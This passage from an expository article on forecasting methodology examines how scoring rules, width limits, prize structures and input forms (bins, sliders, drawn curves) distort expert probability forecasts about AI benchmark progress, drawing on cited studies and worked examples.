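| Normal only, CRPS | 15.0 | 9.0 | 0.005% | −4.48 | 7.52 |
| Normal with limit of 5, log score | 18.6 | 5 | 1 in 6 billion | −6.67 | 8.56 |
| Normal with limit of 5, CRPS | 14.0 | 5 | 1 in 3 trillion | −7.09 | 7.67 |

Every normal curve in the table understates the chance of a score above 50 by at least three quarters. The curve that comes closest also puts 10% of its probability below zero, where no benchmark score can fall.

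The published median moves as well. On the form with the limit, it is 5.3 points above Karim's own median under the log score and 0.8 points above it under CRPS. Karim thinks there is a 76% chance that the score will be below 18.6, the median published under the log score. Without the limit, a reader could at least see from the wide curve that 18.6 was very uncertain. With the limit, the forecast puts 68% of its probability between 13.6 and 23.6, while Karim puts 28% there. For the same reason, Ruth should center her ten-point curve on her mean rather than her median if the organizers use the log score.

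The last column is a reason for concern about judging a form by its average CRPS. Under CRPS, the width limit reduces Karim's published chance of a score above 50 from one in 21,000 to one in 3 trillion but worsens his expected score by only 2%. Under the log score he loses 2.6 nats, which means his forecast's density at the outcome typically falls to about a thirteenth of what it was.

### What a reader can't work out from the report

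Even a reader who knows the form and the scoring rule cannot work out what an expert believes from her report, because many beliefs lead to the same report. Suppose another expert expects a score very close to either 4.2 or 33.0, with equal chances. Her mean is 18.6 and her standard deviation is 14.4, so under the log score she enters the same normal curve as Karim. She considers a score above 50 impossible and he gives it a 6.2% chance, but both published forecasts show 1.5%. With the width limit, everyone whose mean is 18.6 and whose standard deviation is at least 5 enters the same curve.

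Under CRPS, a large change in belief can leave the report nearly unchanged. If Karim raised the mean of his breakthrough scenario from 45 to 70, his chance of a score above 50 would rise from 6% to 20%. But the center of his best normal curve would move only from 15.0 to 15.5 and its standard deviation from 9.0 to 10.1, and the curve would put just 0.03% above 50. Raising the scenario's mean further would make almost no difference. The best report under the log score would reflect his new belief more closely, with 13% above 50.

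An organizer can have good reasons to collect less than a full distribution. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) asks why someone deciding only whether to carry an umbrella should want a whole probability distribution for tomorrow's rain. A form that accepts only normal curves and uses the log score works as a sound way to ask for a mean and a standard deviation, and it misleads only if readers also trust the rest of the curve. Limiting the curve's width makes the reported standard deviation unreliable. Under CRPS, the center of Karim's best normal curve is neither his mean nor his median, and its width isn't his standard deviation, so it is hard to say what question he has answered.

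### The same effect in weather and financial models

Statisticians do the same calculation when they fit a curve to data by minimizing an average score, with the data in place of the belief. In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) compared fits by the log score and by CRPS for temperature forecasts at 11 places in central Europe. With normal curves, the two methods gave different results. At one Alpine site, both made the forecasts too wide overall, so too many temperatures fell near the middle. The CRPS fit covered the middle better, but too many temperatures fell near its 5% and 95% quantiles. When they replaced the normal curve with Student's t, whose tails can be heavier, the two fits nearly agreed and the forecasts were better calibrated.

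They take disagreement between the two fits as a sign that the family of curves is wrong. A forecasting organizer could use the same test, but only after collecting answers in a freer format. An analyst who fitted a normal curve to Karim's full distribution both ways would get centers of 18.6 and 15.0, and would know that a normal curve was a poor summary. The test applies equally to gamma curves fitted to survey answers.

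A score that emphasizes the tail of a forecast may not help if the form can't express a tail. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) fitted deliberately wrong models to simulated financial returns, using several scores, including some that reward accuracy about extreme returns. They found that fitting a model by a given score reliably improves its results on that score only if the model is flexible enough for the score to reward the kind of accuracy it was designed for. In one set-up, the center of the forecast curve was fixed at zero, so the curve couldn't move toward extreme values.

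Karim can move his curve, but that creates a different problem. Suppose the organizers keep the width limit of 5 but use a weighted CRPS that counts only scores above 50. His best normal curve is now centered at about 43, because a lower center would put too little probability above 50. The published median would then be about 43, even though he thinks there is nearly a nine in ten chance that the actual score will be lower.

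### The case for a simple form

People usually defend forcing forecasts into a fixed family of distributions on the grounds that it prevents careless entries. A form with two sliders is quick to fill in and hard to misuse, while somebody with only a rough idea may draw bumps that mean nothing. Smoothing also has precedents in statistics. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that analysts sometimes choose a starting distribution because it makes their results smoother and more stable, but it treats that as a separate purpose from recording what an expert knows.

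A width limit guards against forecasters who accidentally set the width slider too wide. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how common such slips are and how the organizer counts the harm. For example, a forecaster whose belief is a single normal curve with standard deviation 4 might enter 20 by mistake. The formulas for a wrong width show how much score this forecaster would lose, and the table above shows how much Karim loses because of the limit.

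| | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the slip with no limit | 1.13 nats | 2.73 points |
| Cost of the slip with a limit of 5 | 0.04 nats | 0.03 points |
| Extra cost of the limit to Karim | 2.58 nats | 0.15 points |

The limit improves the average log score only if there are at least 2.4 such slips for every forecaster like Karim, but it improves the average CRPS even if forecasters like Karim outnumber the careless ones by 18 to one. An organizer who tests a width limit on past questions using CRPS may therefore find that it improves the forecasts, even though it removes nearly all the information about breakthroughs.

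The defense is strongest when nearly all forecasters have single-peaked beliefs and the width limit is well above any width they would want to enter. That may be true of a benchmark whose scores have changed slowly for years and that will be measured again next month. A simple form also does little harm if readers will use only the center of the forecast and the organizer has chosen a rule that keeps the center where readers expect it. The form is much harder to defend when experts disagree about whether a new method will work, because a width limit then stops people who take both possibilities seriously from entering their beliefs, while those who are sure of either outcome can still enter theirs.

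A form can also catch mistakes without limiting width, by showing forecasters the quantiles their entry implies or asking them to confirm an unusually wide curve. If a wide entry was a mistake, an analyst can still narrow it later. A width limit also doesn't prevent curves that are in the wrong place or too narrow, even though the log score penalizes a normal curve more for being too narrow than for being too wide.

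A more flexible form doesn't guarantee reliable tails, just as flexible models didn't for Wessel and colleagues. If forecasters use the extra freedom badly, the published forecasts will at least reflect their own misjudgment rather than distortions caused by the form.

### What several curves repair

The most direct fix is to let forecasters add curves together. Metaculus has done this with logistic curves, which look like normal curves with somewhat heavier tails. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) gives the formula as a weighted sum of up to five logistic densities, each with its own center and width, where the weights add up to one. A forecaster who uses all five curves can set 14 numbers independently, compared with two for a single curve.

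If a form accepted a mixture of two normal curves, Karim could enter his belief exactly. Two logistic curves would bring him close. With the same weights, means and standard deviations as his two scenarios, they have a median of 13.1 and 5.8% of their probability above 50, compared with 13.3 and 6.2% in his belief. A single curve with separately adjustable left and right sides would help less. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) describes a form with sliders for both sides, which lets a forecaster stretch the upper tail. But the curve still has only one hump, so it would have to put more probability between Karim's two scenarios than he does.

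Letting forecasters combine curves helps only those who do it. Forecasters on Metaculus started with a single logistic curve and had to select "add component" to get another, according to *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which used the platform for Covid-19 forecasts. Someone who never adds a component is as restricted as on a form that allows only one type of curve, though here the restriction comes from habit.

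Mixtures also don't get around a width limit that applies to the whole forecast. Karim's two scenarios are far enough apart to give a standard deviation of 13.2 even if each is a single exact score. If the forecast's standard deviation can't exceed 5, a forecast split between exactly 12 and exactly 45 could put at most 2.4% on 45, where Karim wants 20%. If the limit applies to each curve separately, he can keep both humps at their proper weights, but the higher one would be too narrow. The chance he reports of a score above 50 would then fall to 3.2%, about half of what he believes. A third curve could recover some of the difference.

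An organizer who has already committed to a restricted scoring system can also separate what people report from what the system scores, as *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) shows. The forecaster states a full belief, and a procedure finds and scores the permitted report with the best expected score under that belief. The forecaster has no reason to misstate the belief, because the procedure picks the report they would have chosen themselves. In Karim's case, the contest could keep scoring normal curves with a width limit of 5, while the organizer saved and published the two-humped distribution he entered.

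## Prizes, rankings and how people respond to being paid by score

A proper scoring rule encourages a forecaster to report her true beliefs only if she wants to maximize her expected score. Paying her in proportion to her score gives her that goal, but Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) write in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that organizers rarely do this outside laboratory experiments. Most organizers rank the entrants and reward those at the top, since one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

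### When only the winner gets a prize

Suppose Ruth thinks an AI system has an 80% chance of passing a certain exam this year, and she expects her only rival, Karim, to say 90%. The better Brier score wins the prize. If Ruth reports 80%, she wins only if the system fails, so she has a 20% chance of winning by her own estimate. If she reports 91%, she wins if it passes, which raises her chance to 80%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.012. Witkowski and colleagues use the same two probabilities to show why paying forecasters by rank can reward misreporting even when the scoring rule is proper.

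Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled forecasters who care partly about their own score and partly about beating a rival. Such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they actually believe. Lichtendahl and Winkler also work out what happens when both forecasters compete, and show how a decision maker could correct the reported probabilities afterwards, though that requires some idea of how much the forecasters care about winning.

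On numerical questions, a competitor may be more likely to win by giving a different forecast from the others. Witkowski and colleagues imagine three people forecasting a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three say 0.5, each has a one in three chance of winning. If one of them instead says slightly less than 0.5, that person wins almost half the time.

Some contestants do this deliberately. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest for predicting college basketball games, held on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

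### How much exaggeration helps

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five numerical questions, scored by the rule Metaculus then used. One forecaster knew the exact distribution of every outcome, and 30 rivals knew it only roughly. When the better-informed forecaster reported honestly, she reached the top three 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. She could raise this to 16.2% by distorting the center and width of one forecast, or to 17.3% by changing the width of two.

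In one simulation, the gain from distorting a single forecast shrank considerably after about ten questions. But in another, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled and honest forecasters reached the top five least often of four groups. The group that reached it most often took its forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that contestants may misreport their beliefs even when there are many questions, contrary to what many people expect. A clear leader may want to protect her lead by moving her forecasts toward her rivals'. Suppose there are 32 questions, and on each Ruth knows that one answer is 90% likely, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she reports 90%, she loses when 10 or more answers surprise her. If she reports 70%, halfway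 to her rivals, she loses only when 13 or more do. Her chance of winning rises from 99.92% to over 99.999%. The gain is so small that a real contestant might ignore it, but one who took it would publish forecasts 20 percentage points from her beliefs. The paper also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and neither can predict the other's answers well.

Sempere and Lawsen found another problem at Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site whose score was improper even before anyone turned it into a ranking. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, so if an event happened early, the question closed and the first few forecasts determined the whole score. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen, leaving the question open for a year, a forecaster gets the best expected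 score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks. Many questions about AI milestones can likewise resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus avoids the problem by counting the days left after an early close as zeros. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and that its professional superforecasters used a platform with a proper score.

### Paying by lottery

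Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the same entries and outcomes always produce the same winner. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With n entrants, each person's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the scores come from a proper rule scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ruth can't affect the other entrants' scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score. Against Karim's 90%, an honest report of 80% gives her a 50.5% chance, and a report of 91% gives her 49.9%.

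The drawback is that luck mostly decides who wins. In a contest with n entrants, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, so with 200 entrants even a perfect forecaster has at most a 1% chance. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for contests with many questions, which holds one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. But the proof that honest forecasting is the best strategy in this version also assumes that forecasters regard the questions as independent. Neither version can use the log score, because it has no lower limit.

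Even with independent questions, the second version of the lottery may need a great many of them. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that the number of questions needed to find the best of n forecasters grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest. They know of no significant competition that has used this lottery or a later variant that needs fewer questions. They propose scoring forecasters against the average forecast of their most accurate peers instead of against the outcomes. In data from a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, these scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. However, they have not proved that forecasters do best under this method by reporting honestly. The method also looks risky for AI forecasts, because someone who rightly expected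 a jump in capabilities that her most accurate peers missed would get little credit for it.

### The square of the Peer score

Metaculus divides its tournament prizes among many people. It starts from the *Peer score*, which is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero. Paying people this score would keep them honest, for the same reason as in the lottery. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) devised payments of this type in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. But the payments can be negative, so some forecasters would have to pay to take part.

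Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each forecaster's Peer scores over a tournament, squared the total and divided the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus squares the totals to encourage people to forecast early and on every question. It calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

Squaring a forecaster's total score to set her prize rewards luck as well as skill. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so she can raise her expected prize by making her total less predictable. Ignoring negative totals strengthens this incentive, because a large negative total is treated the same as a small one. With independent questions, the incentive weakens as their number grows, because ten times as many questions multiply the square of the average total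 by 100 but the variance by only 10.

Suppose Ruth enters a tournament in which each question asks whether the score on a different benchmark will jump. She gives every jump a 25% chance, and the other entrants score on average as if they had said 10%. The table shows her expected prize if she reports 50% on every question, as a multiple of her expected prize if she reports 25%. (It treats the sum of everyone's squared totals as fixed, which is a simplification.)

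| Number of questions | Independent jumps | All jumps depend on one new training method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 3.1 |

With 100 independent questions, exaggerating would cut Ruth's expected prize by almost four fifths. If a single training method decides every answer, the 100 questions are effectively one question, and exaggerating triples her expected prize. Reporting 99.9%, the highest probability Metaculus accepts, would raise it to 6.3 times what she would expect from reporting honestly.

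Real AI questions fall somewhere between the two columns, but even a weak correlation matters. If Ruth's scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 questions even out her luck only as well as nine independent ones would, and adding more can never do better than ten independent ones. In this example, ten is too few to make honest forecasting her best strategy. A tournament that mixes benchmark scores with court cases, chip exports and company revenues should come closer to Metaculus's condition than one whose questions are all about benchmarks that depend on the next generation of models.

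Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament, which keeps a cluster of near-duplicates from dominating the result. The weighting can't help much if every question depends on the same thing, because no set of weights would make the questions independent.

### Betting on one scenario

Rankings of AI systems by their forecasting ability have the same weakness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system forecasting, in September 2024, the political and economic events of 2025. Many answers depended on who would win the US presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both results. A system that assumed one winner would do badly about half the time, but would have a much better chance of topping the ranking.

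They illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every question in the contest has a two-in-three chance of resolving "yes"; if tails, one in three. An honest forecaster always says 50% and expects a log score of −0.69 per question. A rival who bets on heads and always says 67% expects −0.64 if the coin lands heads and −0.87 if it lands tails. Another who bets on tails and always says 33% expects the reverse. The honest forecaster has the best expected score before the coin is tossed, but with enough questions she will almost certainly finish second, whichever way it lands.

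The winner of a forecasting contest on the events of 2022 said he had structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. Paleka and colleagues are unsure whether current language models do anything similar, since a model's forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. But an organizer who tests many models and keeps the top scorer may select an overconfident one even if no model adjusts its forecasts to win. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods that start on different dates, so that one lucky bet can't decide the ranking. For AI questions, those periods may have to be far apart, because a successful training method can affect results for years.

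### Why contestants keep their reasons to themselves

When scores add up to zero, forecasters lower their own scores by helping rivals. If Ruth posts a comment that leads every other entrant to double the probability they assign to the eventual outcome, her own Peer score on that question falls by 69 points. Sempere and Lawsen found that five of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One of the top ten told them about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with money at stake. After a thin first round in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organizers began requiring at least three comments from each participant.

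Prizes may not be the cause of low comment rates, since writing comments also takes time. Sempere and Lawsen acknowledge that Metaculus and Good Judgment Open have cooperative communities that frown on gaining at others' expense. But failing to share information matters for AI questions, where one person may know something about a new method that hardly anyone else does. If she explains it, many people can revise their forecasts, but if she only enters her number, it barely moves the published median.

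### Risk aversion and payment by chance

A forecaster with no rivals may still misreport if she dislikes risk. Suppose the organizers pay Ruth $8 minus $8 times her Brier score, and she believes an event has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% earns her $7.68 if it happens and $2.88 if it doesn't. Reporting 70% earns her $7.28 or $4.08, which is a little less on average but also less of a gamble. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment would do best to report 74%. Economists long suspected that risk aversion explained why people in experiments tended to report probabilities too close to 50%.

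One correction is to measure the bias and remove it afterwards. Offerman and colleagues did this in 2009 by having people report known probabilities and using the answers to adjust their other reports. Another is to pay forecasters in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui give the forecaster a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than a random number. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, her chance of the prize is one minus her Brier score. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, her attitude to risk no longer matters, and she has the best chance of winning if she reports her belief. In their experiments, reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under direct payment by Brier score.

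Here are the chances for someone who believes an event is 80% likely.

| Report | Chance of prize if it happens | Chance of prize if it doesn't | Overall chance, given an 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The overall chance of winning changes very little near the honest report. With an $8 prize, an error of ten points costs 8 cents on average, so nobody has a financial reason to spend even a few minutes correcting it. Metaculus's scores are also fairly flat. For the same belief of 80%, its Baseline score, which compares a forecast with an uninformed one, averages 28 for a report of 80%, 24 for 70% and 21 for 90%.

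### What happened when students saw the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report truthfully under the binarized rule, as theory predicts. They recruited undergraduates in Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked either a red or a blue urn. The students saw on screen the odds that it had picked the red one, such as 3 in 10, and then had to say how likely red was. Any answer that differed from the odds on the screen was a misreport. The instructions in every version said that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning an $8 prize.

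In the main version, students also saw their exact chances of winning for each possible report, as in the middle columns of the table above. They misreported 41.5% of the time, and those misreports were off by an average of 17 points. A second group, which didn't see those numbers, misreported 21.7% of the time. The difference came almost entirely from questions where the odds weren't even. On those, 28% of the first group's answers erred toward 50%, compared with 6% of the second group's.

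A third group saw the same numbers and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. Its members misreported 32.5% of the time and no longer leaned toward 50%, so part of the problem was that people found the two chances hard to combine. A fourth group began without the numbers but learned after each round what its answers had earned. Its members misreported 22% of the time in the first two rounds and 34% in the last two. A further group chose among pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs, and most people took a more even pair over the one with the best overall odds.

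Students who avoided risk in a separate test were no more likely to misreport, so risk aversion doesn't explain the misreporting. Some students seem to have wanted a decent chance of winning whatever happened. Several wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. The temptation to misreport for this reason may be strongest when an event is very unlikely. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 11% raises her chance of the prize if it happens from 2% to 21%, while her overall chance falls by one percentage point. Forecasters who reasoned this way about a sudden jump in AI capabilities would report a probability about ten times as high as the one they believed.

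Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition using the binarized rule. When participants were not given the numbers, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, but the difference disappeared when participants were given them.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the center, but did not test new people. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes a new online experiment in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another method that in theory rewards truthful answers with simply asking people. The more elaborate methods did not always produce better data. Earlier laboratory studies had generally favored paying people, so the case against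 payment is far from settled. The Pittsburgh results are mainly evidence against showing people the full schedule of chances.

### From students to AI experts

The students only had to copy a number from the screen, whereas an AI expert has to work out an answer. Payment might persuade her to think harder, and that effect wouldn't show up in an experiment with known odds. The experiment also covered only single probabilities, for which 50% is an obvious safe choice. The equivalent for a whole distribution of benchmark scores is unclear, although a forecaster who wanted some reward under every outcome would probably widen hers.

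People on forecasting platforms are probably the closest parallel, since they see their scores after each question, much as the students learned their earnings after each round. But they have far more practice, and the log score penalizes mistakes differently. Where prizes depend on rank or on squared scores, forecasters also have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts, which may offset any pull toward the center.

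Many of the AI researchers who answer surveys aren't paid for accuracy. With no prize to hedge or gamble for, they should hardly be affected by the distortions in this section, but they also have no score-based reward for taking care. The Pittsburgh group that didn't see its chances of winning suggests that most people will report a probability they already know when simply asked for it, though even that group had $8 at stake. Experts who forecast under their own names may still compete for prestige, which Sempere and Lawsen point out can matter more than prize money. They also note that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicize. An expert who is alone in predicting a breakthrough may become well known if it happens, and few people will remember the forecast if it doesn't.

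## Experiments on how a distribution is asked for

Because AI experts usually work out a probability only when someone asks for it, the format of the question can change their answers even when no money is involved. Psychologists and economists have tested this by asking people the same question in different formats. Nearly all the participants were members of the public forecasting things like temperatures, sports results and other people's tastes. Tests with experts are rare, partly because of the cost. Mikkola and colleagues point out that a realistic test needs highly qualified people to do complex tasks with unfamiliar software.

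### Asking for a range or for a probability

An organizer can ask Ruth for a range that she is 80% sure will contain the best score, or ask her how likely the best score is to fall between 15 and 75. People who name a range themselves usually make it too narrow, which psychologists call *overprecision*. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) compared the two formats in two experiments. People were overconfident when they produced ranges, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged how likely the same ranges were to contain the answer.

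The three also proposed a form that makes use of this. It shows a range and asks how likely the true value is to fall inside it. The form then narrows the range if the answer is above a target, such as 90%, or widens it if the answer is below, until the answer matches the target. This gave less overconfident ranges than asking for them directly, according to *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010). But people went back to narrow ranges as soon as they had to name their own, so the form had probably not changed how they thought about the problem.

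One explanation is naïve sampling, in which people recall a few similar cases and treat them as if they showed the full spread of possible outcomes. The term appears in the title of an earlier paper by Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*. Suppose Ruth remembers how much the record rose in a year on four comparable benchmarks, and that those rises and the next one are random draws from the same distribution. The share of her four cases that fall in a given range is, on average, the right probability for that range. But the range from her smallest case to her largest has only a 60% chance of containing the next rise, because the next rise is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth among the five, and it falls outside her range if it ranks first or fifth. She would need 19 cases to raise that chance to 90%,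 and few AI experts can recall that many comparable benchmarks.

### Filling in bins

Haran, Moore and Morewedge tested a form that divides the whole scale into ranges, or *bins*, and asks for the probability of each, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. To get a 90% range from the answers, they started with the most probable bin and added neighboring bins, and part of a bin if necessary, until the total reached 90%. They compared these ranges with 90% ranges that people named directly.

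| What people estimated | Participants | Named ranges containing the answer | Bin-based ranges containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The ranges from the bins did better because they were wider. For the presidents, they averaged 36 years wide, against 18 for the ranges people named. The midpoints of the ranges from the bins were no closer to the truth. In the Pittsburgh experiment, people also gave their 5% and 95% quantiles in two separate questions. Those ranges were about as wide on average as the ones from the bins, but they contained the answer only 74% of the time, partly because a few very wide answers had raised the average.

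The temperature results are weaker evidence than they look. Everyone in each experiment forecast much the same weather, and the actual temperatures varied by less than 10°F, so the hit rates depend on only a few outcomes. The experiment on presidents used 16 different answers, so it gives a better idea of the effect, although it tested memory rather than forecasting.

Analysts have little reason to trust that stretching all named ranges by the same factor would correct them. Judging by the hit rates in the table, the ranges would need to be about 1.5, 4.4 and 2.2 times as wide if errors followed a normal curve, though some of that variation is luck. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently. He has more hope for psychological ones, but says he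 doesn't know this literature very well.

### Do bins make people less confident?

Haran and colleagues thought that bins worked by making people consider outcomes they would otherwise have overlooked. Their evidence was that people who first filled in bins for some presidents then gave wider ranges for others, averaging 21 years instead of 16.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected another cause. People who see ten empty bins may feel obliged to put something in most of them, including bins for outcomes they consider impossible. That would widen the range without making them less confident. To test this, Hu and Simmons asked participants for a best guess, had a random group fill in bins, and then asked everyone how likely their guess was to be right or nearly right. They ran ten such studies with about 11,000 people in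 total.

The bins usually increased confidence, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it. In two studies of basketball scores, people estimated the chance that their guess was within five points of the result. Those who filled in bins gave estimates about five percentage points higher than those who did not. Across 46 comparisons in nine studies, nearly all the differences were in this direction, though most were small. People were already overconfident without the bins. In a study of football scores, they gave their guesses a 60% chance of being within five points of the result, but only 38% were.

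Giving probabilities to the bins seems to have caused the increase. When people just ticked the bins that might contain the answer, without giving probabilities, their confidence did not consistently rise or fall. Most people who gave probabilities put more than half in the three bins nearest their guess, and seeing this may have reassured them. Hu and Simmons also found good evidence that people filled in some bins out of a sense of duty. In two studies, some people ticked the possible bins before giving probabilities, and more than 60% of them then gave some probability to bins they hadn't ticked.

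The two teams' results are compatible. Hu and Simmons mostly reproduced the wider ranges, although a cleaner test of the carry-over to later questions failed. Their confidence questions concern outcomes close to the best guess, while the width of a 90% range depends on the tails. People can become more confident in outcomes near their best guess and still put a few percent in each distant bin. The ranges people name are also a poor measure of confidence. In the study of football scores, the width of these ranges had almost no correlation with people's willingness to bet on their guesses (−0.05), compared with 0.28 for the other confidence measures.

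If Ruth fills in ten bins and puts 2% on scores above 90, she may believe that such a score has a 2% chance, or she may have disliked leaving the box empty. The difference may not matter to an organizer who only wants 90% ranges that contain the answer 90% of the time, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether experts take a jump in capabilities seriously.

### How the form divides the scale

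The choice of bins can also move probability from one part of the scale to another. People tend to shift their answers toward an even spread over the bins they see, an effect called *partition dependence*, which Fox and Clemen studied. Suppose, for illustration, that Ruth's answers on any form give four-fifths weight to her belief and one-fifth to an even spread. She gives a 30% chance to a score above 50.

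| Bins on the form | Even spread's chance of a score above 50 | Ruth's reported chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20, 20–30, 30–40, 40–50, 50–100 | 20% | 28% |
| 10–50, 50–60, 60–70, 70–80, 80–100 | 80% | 40% |

Neither form contains a biased question, and a reader who saw only the published figure of 28% or 40% would have no reason to suspect that the bins had affected it.

Bins of equal width don't completely solve the problem. In their Washington experiment, Haran and colleagues randomly varied both the number of bins and the span of temperatures they covered. People who saw about twice as many bins used only about 50% more of them (6.4 on average instead of 4.2), so finer bins led to narrower forecasts. But when the span doubled and each bin stayed 10°F wide, the average range barely changed, from 33.4°F to 33.5°F. A strong pull toward spreading probability evenly over the whole scale would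 have widened the forecasts on the longer scale. With only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The order of the bins matters too. In *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, Hu and Simmons (2024) compared a form that has a slider for each bin with the Distribution Builder, on which people stack markers to make a bar chart. In ten studies with 14,553 people, the Distribution Builder was more accurate than sliders, except when most of the probability was on low values and a long tail stretched upward, where the results were mixed. Decision Science News' *A JavaScript library for adding distribution builders to your experiments* traces the idea back to poker chips in the 1970s and mentions an earlier study, by Goldstein and Rothschild, in which the Distribution Builder outperformed conventional methods.

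Their explanation is that people using sliders often start with the lowest bins and put too much there. This does little harm when most of the probability belongs in those bins. To test this, they gave some people sliders in reverse order, with the highest bin first. The table shows the average error, measured as the largest gap between the reported and correct CDFs. An error of 0.20 means that the two running totals differ by 20 percentage points where they are furthest apart.

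| Correct distribution | Distribution Builder | Sliders, lowest bin first | Sliders, highest bin first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low values, long upper tail | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Mostly high values, long lower tail | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Reversing the sliders reversed the pattern, as the explanation predicts. In another study, Hu and Simmons used bins of unequal width, which can make a symmetrical distribution look lopsided on screen. The better tool tended to depend on how the distribution looked on the form rather than on its real shape.

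For AI forecasts, this habit could bias answers to two closely related questions in opposite directions. Extra probability on the first bins makes progress look slower if the bins are benchmark scores listed from lowest to highest, but faster if they are years when AI might first reach a given score, listed from earliest to latest. An organizer who compared the two forecasts might conclude that the experts were contradicting themselves.

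### Drawing a forecast on screen

Even people who know exactly which distribution they want to enter often fail to do so. Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, showed 372 online workers a series of bar charts and paid them for copying each one as closely as possible in 15 or 45 seconds. Each person used one of four tools:

- Click-and-Drag, which lets people draw a line by placing and moving points
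- a slider for each bin
- a text box for each bin
- a single bell-shaped curve with three handles, for its position, width and lopsidedness

The researchers modeled the curve on Metaculus's input form but did not have the platform's code. A perfect copy scored 100. For a complete forecast, a score of 60 meant a fifth of the probability was in the wrong bins.

| Chart to copy | Click-and-Drag | Sliders | Text boxes | Single curve |
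|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 bins | 69 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 30 bins | 52 | 26 | 20 | 48 |
| One symmetrical hump | 70 | 45 | 41 | 60 |
| Two humps | 54 | 50 | 43 | 37 |

With seven bins, the traditional sliders did as well as any other method. With 30, people who had to set each bin separately ran out of time or patience. The single curve scored lowest on charts with two humps, which it cannot draw, but lack of effort also explains some of its low scores. Users started with a ready-made curve that earned some money even if left unchanged, and only two of the 95 made a real attempt on at least 21 of the 24 charts.

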